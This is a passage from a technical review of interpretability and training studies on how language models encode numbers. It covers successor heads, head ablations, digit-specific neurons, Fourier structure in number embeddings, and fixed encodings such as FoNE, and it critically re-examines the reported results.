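The 64-prompt result and the 38.2% figure both concern the direct effect. The paper's main text describes a procedure that matches the appendix's definition of the indirect effect, but the results suggest that the wording is wrong rather than the experiment. The appendix repeats the analysis using the head's output on randomly chosen text as the replacement instead, and the shares for the direct effect are similar.

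| Effect | Replacement | Succession | Acronyms | Greater-than | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | random text | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Indirect | average | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% |
| Indirect | random text | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11% | 8% |
| Total | average | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Total | random text | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% |

Gould and colleagues take the low indirect shares as some evidence that later components matter little for succession. The comparison is weaker than it looks because each row's percentages are shares of a different total. If the total indirect effect were much larger than the total direct effect, 6.5% of it could still be more than 33% of the direct effect. The table shows that succession is a small part of the head's effect through later layers, and that about 70% of that effect fits none of the four categories.

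The total effect is the best guide to how much the model depends on the head, because it includes any compensation by later layers. Succession is still the largest of the four categories by this measure, at 27% to 30%. But even this row gives only shares, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the model would lose on counting without the head.

Other models may rely more on indirect effects. Lan and colleagues suspected that in GPT-2 Small, the MLP immediately after the successor head produces most of the successor. Pythia-1.4B can't use this exact arrangement because the attention heads and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so the MLP in layer 12 never receives the output of the head in the same layer.

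### Removing heads chosen by attention pattern

Xu measured accuracy directly in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has about 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. Each model had to predict the next item in 118 sequences, each made up of five days, months, ordinal words or numbers. Xu selected the five heads in each model that attended most selectively to the last item and replaced their outputs with averages. As a control, Xu removed five random heads from the same layers, repeating this with ten different selections.

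| Model | Accuracy before removal | Drop, selected heads | Drop, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | 38 points | 21 points (± 30) |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | 81 points | 58 points (± 18) |
| OLMoE | 76.3% | 2 points | 21 points (± 32) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the ten random selections. In OLMo, removing the selected heads reduced accuracy to zero, but removing random heads from the same layer also eliminated most of the model's accuracy. In Pythia, removing random heads reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 73 points, so the 38-point drop from removing the selected heads is not unusual. None of the three results shows that the selected heads matter more for succession than other heads in the same layers.

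Using a single random set of heads as a control would have been misleading. Xu's first control for Pythia lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, which would have made the selected heads seem about eleven times as important as random ones. With ten random sets, the ratio fell to 1.8.

This variation comes mainly from the first layer, which contains all five selected heads in OLMo and the two highest-ranked heads in OLMoE. Heads in the first layer help process every input token, so removing several of them disrupts the model whether or not it is counting.

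A more basic problem is that Xu selected heads by where they attend, whereas Gould and colleagues define successor heads by their output. Suppose three heads all attend to "Thursday", but one promotes "Friday", another copies "Thursday", and the third records only that the word is a weekday. Their attention patterns would be identical, but only the first would be a successor head. Selecting by attention can therefore include heads that do something else and miss a successor head whose attention is less concentrated.

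The first-layer attention heads in OLMo are especially poor candidates because they run before the MLP and never receive the MLP output that the effective OV circuit uses as the head's input. A better test would calculate every head's successor score, remove the heads with the highest scores, and compare the result with that of removing random heads from the same layers.

Xu's other ablations show that counting depends on more than the successor head. Removing heads that attend mainly to the previous token lowered accuracy by 28 points in Pythia and 58 points in OLMoE. Such heads may help a model recognise that neighbouring items are in order. Lan and colleagues report that an earlier head does this in GPT-2 Small.

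### Neurons for separate digits of an answer

Baeumel and colleagues intervened later in the calculation, by swapping the activity of MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B. The swaps changed one digit of an answer and left the others alone, with success rates of 33% to 68.5% for addition. They selected the neurons with a score that measures how well a neuron's activity distinguishes the digit pairs in one column. A neuron that responds similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 gets a high score for the units column, because all three sums have 7 + 1 there.

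| Model | Task | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

Each figure is the share of problems in which the swap produced exactly the intended answer. None of the three models' tokenizers splits these numbers into separate digits.

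These rates are mostly higher than those for the digit flip, probably because a swap copies activity that the model produced on another problem, while the digit flip constructs an artificial vector. But a swap doesn't depend on how the neurons represent a digit, so its success isn't evidence that they represent digits on a circle. It shows only that a group of neurons affects one digit of the result more than the others.

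The three groups are also large, together containing about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B on average. The separation between them was incomplete. When the researchers swapped the units group in additions, the probability of the intended answer rose by 31 percentage points, but the probability of an answer with both the units and tens digits from the other sum also rose, by 11 points. Nearly 30 points went to numbers that did not match any combination of digits from the two sums. These problems contained no carries, so carrying can't explain why the tens digit changed. The units neurons may also encode some information about the tens.

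In Llama 3 70B, the probability of the original answer fell by only 29 to 41 points in additions, compared with 57 to 79 in the smaller Llama model. The selected neurons evidently affect the answer less in the larger model, and neurons outside the groups may contribute more to it.

### Digits and size together in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, as summarised by Baeumel and colleagues, describes an addition mechanism with two pathways. One estimates the approximate size of the result, while the other computes its units digit using features that resemble entries in an addition table. One such feature, described in a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, responds when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

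For 36 + 59, the author's own example, this feature would favour 85, 95 and 105 equally. An estimate of about 93 from the other pathway would then select 95. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct answer. An estimate of 89 would select 85, so here too a faulty estimate of size could look like a single wrong digit.

### Heads that count down to a length

Writing a ten-word sentence also requires a number, but the model has to track how far it is from that target rather than find the number's successor. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied this in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'".

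From about layer 4 to layer 18, copying the vector at "-word" from a prompt with a smaller target into a prompt with a larger one made the model much more likely to write the final word early. After layer 18, copying it had almost no effect, so the model must read the target length from that position by then. Three heads in layer 18 produced noticeable output from that position. One was most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third near the end. Their combined output was largest just before the target length.

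The researchers also examined how these heads compare the target length with the current position. A head's attention to an earlier position depends on how well that position's key vector matches the current position's query vector. In the countdown heads, the keys for different target lengths lie along a curve, and so do the queries for different positions. For two of the three heads, the match is best when the position roughly equals the target length. This is a value encoding, because nearby lengths have similar vectors and there is no separate circle for each digit.

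The same heads also work with lengths that the prompt never states. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the vectors at their closing marks with vectors from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then expected a third string to end at about the shorter length. This is strong evidence that the model uses the length information at those marks. The evidence for the heads' role is less direct, since it comes from the size of their outputs and the match between keys and queries. Dunefsky and colleagues report no experiment that removes the three heads to test whether the model can still end its sentences at the right length.

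## Training experiments on where base-ten structure comes from

Editing a vector can show that a model uses a number's digits, but not why the model learned to encode them. *Convergent Evolution* trained small language models from scratch and changed one ingredient at a time: the training text, the network design, the tokenizer, or the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights).

### Why a spike is not enough

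The researchers used Llama 3's tokenizer and studied the embedding vectors e(n) of the numbers 0 to 999. Their first measurement is the Fourier spectrum, which gives the strength of each wave in the vectors:

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

Here N is 1000 and the period is 1/ν. A spike at period 10 means that the squared length of F(1/10) is noticeably larger than the values at neighbouring frequencies.

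The second measurement is a linear classifier that predicts n mod T for held-out numbers. Guessing is right half the time for T = 2 but only a tenth of the time for T = 10, so the researchers correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

As a percentage, κ is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. At T = 10, a κ of 85 corresponds to an accuracy of 86.5%.

Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every language model examined and in older word vectors such as GloVe. They even appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because round numbers are more common than their neighbours. These counts have a clear period of 10, but they can hardly be used to tell a number ending in 3 from one ending in 7.

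The paper's theorem explains how this is possible. Let Φ_T be the total power of the waves that repeat every T numbers. Dividing Φ_T by N gives the average squared distance between the mean vector of each residue class and the mean of all the vectors. A large Φ_10 therefore means that numbers ending in 3 differ on average from numbers ending in 7, but the individual vectors may still overlap. The theorem has two parts:

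- If Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can classify n mod T better than chance.
- However large Φ_T is, there are embeddings for which no linear classifier beats chance by more than an arbitrarily small margin.

The first part is slightly too strong. If the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 lie on a line at −1, 0, 1 and 0, the even and odd numbers both average 0, so Φ_2 is zero. But a classifier that calls everything above 0.5 even and the rest odd still gets three of the four right. Perfect linear classification does require different averages, so cleanly separated residues still require a spike.

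The paper proves the second part with a construction on a single line. Every number can be written as n = r + mT, where r is the residue and m counts the complete blocks of T below n. For 375 and T = 10, r is 5 and m is 37. The construction places n at

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

The constant A sets the distance between the class averages and therefore the height of the spike. B spreads out the numbers within each class. It has no effect on the spike, because every class contains the same values of m. The paper's illustration uses A = 5 with two values of B:

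| Number | Position with B = 0.03 | Position with B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 375 | 26.11 | 1172 |
| 376 | 31.11 | 1177 |
| 385 | 26.14 | 1203 |
| 475 | 26.41 | 1482 |

With the small B, all the numbers ending in 5 lie within 3 units of each other, and those ending in 6 start 5 units further along, so nine cuts separate the ten classes perfectly. With the large B, numbers with other endings lie between 375 and 385. A linear classifier can still divide the line into only ten pieces, and any long piece contains all ten endings in almost equal numbers. The best possible accuracy falls to about 10.9%, although the spike is as tall as before.

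In the second case, a nonlinear probe could still recover the residue, since every number has its own position. In a real embedding with many dimensions, spread within classes makes them harder to separate only if it lies along the directions that distinguish the classes. The spectrum adds up the power over all dimensions, so it can't show whether the spread lies along those directions.

### The same text in different networks

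The main experiment compared models of about 300 million parameters, trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. One was a transformer, the design behind the Llama and GPT models. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), from 1997, is a recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer recurrent networks. The table gives κ at T = 10 for two optimizers, AdamW and the more recent Muon.

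| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 | 72 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 78 | 70 |
| Mamba-2 | 77 | 80 |
| LSTM | not trained | near 0 |

The LSTM had a larger Φ_10 than the transformer but stayed at chance. The paper's main comparison is not quite fair, because the models that scored 85 and 78 were trained with Muon and the LSTM was trained with AdamW, but the gap remains when all the models use AdamW.

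The LSTM's number embeddings varied far more in some directions than in others, with a ratio of 8,569 between the largest and smallest variance within classes. The periodic signal disappeared in the directions with the most variation. The embeddings' spectrum also closely resembled that of the plain frequency counts, so they may have encoded little about a number beyond how common it is.

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are also recurrent, so recurrence can't explain why the LSTM differs from them. Using 4 layers instead of 12 did not help. Adding residual connections, which pass each layer's input on alongside its output, reduced the ratio to 1,048 and raised κ to 39 at T = 10 and 85 at T = 2. The LSTM also had fewer parameters than the other models, so the remaining gap may have several causes.

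The choice of optimizer made a moderate difference, but neither AdamW nor Muon was best for every network. In the Muon runs, AdamW still updated the embeddings, while Muon updated the weight matrices in the rest of the network. A change in how the later layers learn can therefore affect how clearly the embeddings separate the digits.

### Residues other than the last digit

The transformer trained with Muon reached a κ of 96 at T = 2 and 85 at T = 10, but only 64 at T = 5. A linear classifier can't recover residues modulo 5 from a units circle alone, so a strong units circle and a weaker wave with period 5 would explain the lower score at T = 5. For T = 3, 7 and 9, the classifier stayed near chance.

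Large pretrained models had a κ close to 100 at T = 2, 5 and 10, and some also encoded residues unrelated to base ten. Llama 3 8B scored 99.8 at T = 3 but was at chance at T = 7. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 84 at T = 7 and 92 at T = 9.

The result for T = 3 helps decide between separate digits and whole-number waves. The residue of n modulo 3 depends on the sum of n's digits. If the embeddings stored each digit separately, in whatever format, a linear classifier could be right for at most 91% of the numbers below 1000, by the author's calculation. A linear classifier on Llama 3 8B's embeddings is right for over 99%, so the embeddings must contain information that combines the digits, such as a wave with period 3. Levy and Geva's low scores in base 3 don't contradict this, because their probes had to recover all seven base-3 digits.

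### Which parts of the text matter

To find out what the models learn from, the researchers kept the transformer and Muon but altered the training data in four ways.

To isolate numbers from one another, one experiment divided each sequence into segments containing at most k numbers and prevented the model from attending across segments. With k = 8, κ at T = 10 was 77, close to the original 85. It fell to 53 with k = 2 and 45 with k = 1. With k = 1, no number could interact with any other, so the surrounding words must have supplied the information. Isolating numbers also shortens the text around them, so the drop doesn't come only from losing the other numbers.

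**Short contexts.** The researchers cut the text into windows and trained on each window separately. κ was 72 with windows of 64 tokens, 52 with windows of 8, and 47 with windows of 4. It was still 41 with windows of 2, where each token has only one neighbour.

**Swapped numbers.** Replacing the numbers in each sequence with a run of consecutive numbers from other documents lowered κ to 29. The new numbers still followed one another in a natural order but were unrelated to the words around them.

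**Resampled numbers.** This experiment replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to its frequency in the whole corpus. This preserved the frequencies but removed all links between numbers and their contexts, and κ fell to chance level.

The spikes remained after all four changes, including the last, so frequencies alone can produce a spike. Separable digits depend on context, but no single source of context accounts for the whole effect, since a model can learn part of the structure from words and part from other numbers. Two older methods that use only co-occurrence counts, word2vec and a matrix method called PPMI, reached 29 and 27 on the same text.

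The structure also seems to help with arithmetic. When the researchers trained the models further on six- and nine-digit addition, the original model learned much faster than the one trained on resampled numbers. But resampling removed everything the text could teach about numbers, so something other than separable digits may explain the difference. An earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues better isolates the effect of the embeddings. Models they trained on addition from scratch were less accurate than pretrained ones, but giving them only the pretrained number embeddings fixed this.

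### Learning from addition alone

Base-ten structure could come from sources other than ordinary text. The researchers also trained transformers only on addition problems, using two optimizers and two random starting points.

In one set of runs, the numbers had up to nine digits and took up to three tokens. Every run produced sharp spikes and a κ close to 100 for T = 2, 5 and 10. A circular probe predicted the last digit of held-out tokens with 84% accuracy.

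In the other set, both numbers and their sum were below 1000, so each was a single token. The spectrum varied from run to run, κ stayed near chance, and a circular probe was right 11% of the time. Not all of these runs learned to add, but that does not fully explain the missing structure. One AdamW run learned to solve new problems after a sudden jump in accuracy, and its embeddings still had no linearly separable digits.

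The difference comes from wrapping. Take 437,598 + 215,764 = 653,362, with each number divided into groups of three digits from the right. The last groups add up to 598 + 764 = 1362, but the model has to write 362 and carry 1. In general, each group of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000.

The model must therefore give the same last token for 598 + 764 = 1362 as for 198 + 164 = 362, although the sums differ by 1000. These sums fall at the same point on a circle with period 1000, whereas they would be far apart on a line.

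The same wrapping favours some shorter periods over others. Subtracting 1000 doesn't change a number's residue modulo 2, 5 or 10, because all three divide 1000. The model can compute the last digit of the answer from the last digits of the two groups, whether or not the sum wrapped. Subtracting 1000 does change the residue modulo 3, since 1362 is divisible by 3 but 362 leaves a remainder of 2. The models also used the same matrix for input and output, so training them to score 362 correctly directly shaped its embedding.

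Single-token sums below 1000 never wrap around. A line, a circle or a set of memorised answers can all fit the training problems, and which one the model learns depends on the initialization and optimizer.

A further test on six-digit addition changed only the tokenizer. Three-digit tokens produced the periodic structure, while tokens of up to six digits did not. This supports the explanation, although with up to a million different number tokens, each one also appears much less often in training.

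Sums modulo 1000 encourage a network to use circles, but results in other bases suggest that this pressure is not always sufficient. Models trained on base-15 addition separated residues modulo 3, 5 and 15, as expected. In base 16, the spikes appeared at arbitrary periods and the probes stayed at chance. By the same argument, parity should have been separable in base 16, because 2 divides 16 and parity therefore survives wrapping. The paper suggests that base 16 is harder because 16, unlike 10 and 15, can't be split into smaller factors with no common divisor greater than 1. This would explain why a model can't break the problem into independent smaller ones, but not why it failed to learn parity.

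### A theory based on co-occurrence

For text, there is a mathematical account of how waves can arise without any arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words appear near each other compared with chance:

M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))].

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn the strongest patterns in this table.

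Suppose that M depends only on the distance between two words in a sequence, so that January and March have the same value as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. If the sequence also wraps around, the main patterns in the table are always sines and cosines, and each word's vector consists of waves over its position. How M changes with distance determines the strength of each wave. In their data on months and years, M fell roughly exponentially with distance, which gives a wave of frequency k the amplitude

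a(k) = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)),

where σ measures how slowly M falls. The slowest waves are the strongest, so months form a circle. Years don't wrap around, and they form an open curve with small ripples from the faster waves. The vectors of word embeddings and large language models matched these predictions well.

The circle of months still appeared when the researchers deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia data. Words such as "ski" appear more often with winter months than with summer ones, and there are enough seasonal words to place the months in order. The transformer with isolated numbers may have learned some digit structure in the same way, since it too had to rely on the surrounding words.

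But the theory does not yet explain base ten. Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as an example of an open sequence, but tested times and places. If M fell exponentially with the distance between numbers, the amplitudes would also change smoothly, and the wave with period 10 would be hardly stronger than those with periods 9 and 11. A spike at period 10 would require M to rise again at distances of 10, 20 and 30, so numbers that end in the same digit would have to share contexts more often than their distance alone would predict. Counting number pairs in a large body of text by the distance between the numbers would show whether they do.

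### Do separate digits resist noise?

Levy and Geva suggest a different kind of reason, which is that separate digits resist noise. Their example of a 1% error in 120 applies the same percentage to quantities of very different sizes, so it doesn't establish the advantage by itself. A fairer comparison gives each encoding the same overall strength and measures how large an error it can tolerate. This report's author calculated the following figures for the numbers 0 to 999, using vectors with an average squared length of 1 and a decoder that picks the nearest valid number.

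| Encoding | Error it always tolerates |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced points on one line | 0.0017 |
| Three decimal digit circles | 0.18 |
| Waves with periods 10, 100 and 1000 | 0.18 |
| Ten binary digits | 0.32 |

Resistance to noise could explain why models don't rely on a single line, but not why they use base ten. Digit circles tolerate errors about a hundred times as large as a line does, but whole-number waves tolerate just as much, and binary digits tolerate even more. Levy and Geva attribute the use of base ten to the training data, where decimal digits are often useful.

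They offer the noise argument as a discussion point and report no experiment on it, and none of the training experiments above tests it either. In the architecture comparison, only the LSTM was trained with dropout, which adds noise by randomly switching off parts of a network. The LSTM was also the only model that failed to separate the digits, but it differed from the others in too many ways for this to count against the noise argument.

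Researchers could directly test whether more noise in number vectors leads to more separable digits by training otherwise identical models with different amounts of noise. They could also add a small error to a number's vector in a trained model and see whether later layers move the vector back towards the nearest valid digit.

### Building decimal waves into a model

*FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) builds in base-ten structure by replacing the learned embeddings of numbers with fixed ones. Every number becomes one token, whatever its length. Its vector contains a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 10, 100, 1000 and so on, with shorter periods for decimal places, so each digit takes two dimensions.

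For each digit of the answer, the model outputs a pair of coordinates, and the decoder picks the closest of ten points spaced 36 degrees apart on a circle. The input represents the whole number as waves, so the network has to learn to convert these waves into a separate point for each digit.

Zhou and colleagues trained models from scratch on one type of arithmetic problem at a time and compared FoNE with three alternatives: one token per digit, Llama 3's tokens of up to three digits, and xVal, which multiplies a single vector by the number's value.

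| Task | FoNE | One token per digit | Llama 3 tokens | xVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with decimals | 100% | 99.85% | 97.94% | 0.44% |
| Subtraction | 100% | 99.71% | 91.66% | 3.41% |
| Multiplication | 98.56% | 81.21% | 8.05% | 0% |

FoNE also reached 99% accuracy on decimal addition after 6,400 training examples, while the two standard tokenizations needed 409,600. xVal's poor results fit the noise calculation, since xVal stores each number as a position on one line.

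In further tests, adding waves based on periods 2 and 5 made almost no difference, although pretrained models have both. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra waves make natural representations more robust, but did not test this. Using only waves based on period 5 reduced accuracy to below 5%, because the model could no longer distinguish 2 from 7.

Encoding digits as points on circles helped but was not essential. A model given each digit as a plain number, so that 567 became [5, 6, 7], reached 99.3% accuracy on addition with decimals after 100 passes through the data. FoNE, which uses the circles, exceeded that after six passes. The model with plain digits often confused 8 with 9, probably because rescaling inside the network makes vectors such as [8, 8, 8] and [9, 9, 9] almost identical.

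Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, training small models on several numerical tasks and ordinary text at once, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Models using FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. The paper shows that a network can add FoNE numbers just by adding angles, but to multiply them it must first recover the digits, multiply and carry, and then convert the result back into sines and cosines.

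The BitTokens encoding represents each number by its binary digits in the standard computer format, and it reached nearly perfect accuracy on comparison and basic arithmetic. FoNE's success shows that a network can learn exact addition from decimal waves, and with far fewer examples. It is not evidence that ordinary training produces these waves because of how well they work. If training favored encodings for that reason, BitTokens' results would suggest that language models should represent numbers in binary, but Levy and Geva's probes recovered complete numbers far less often in base 2 than in base 10.
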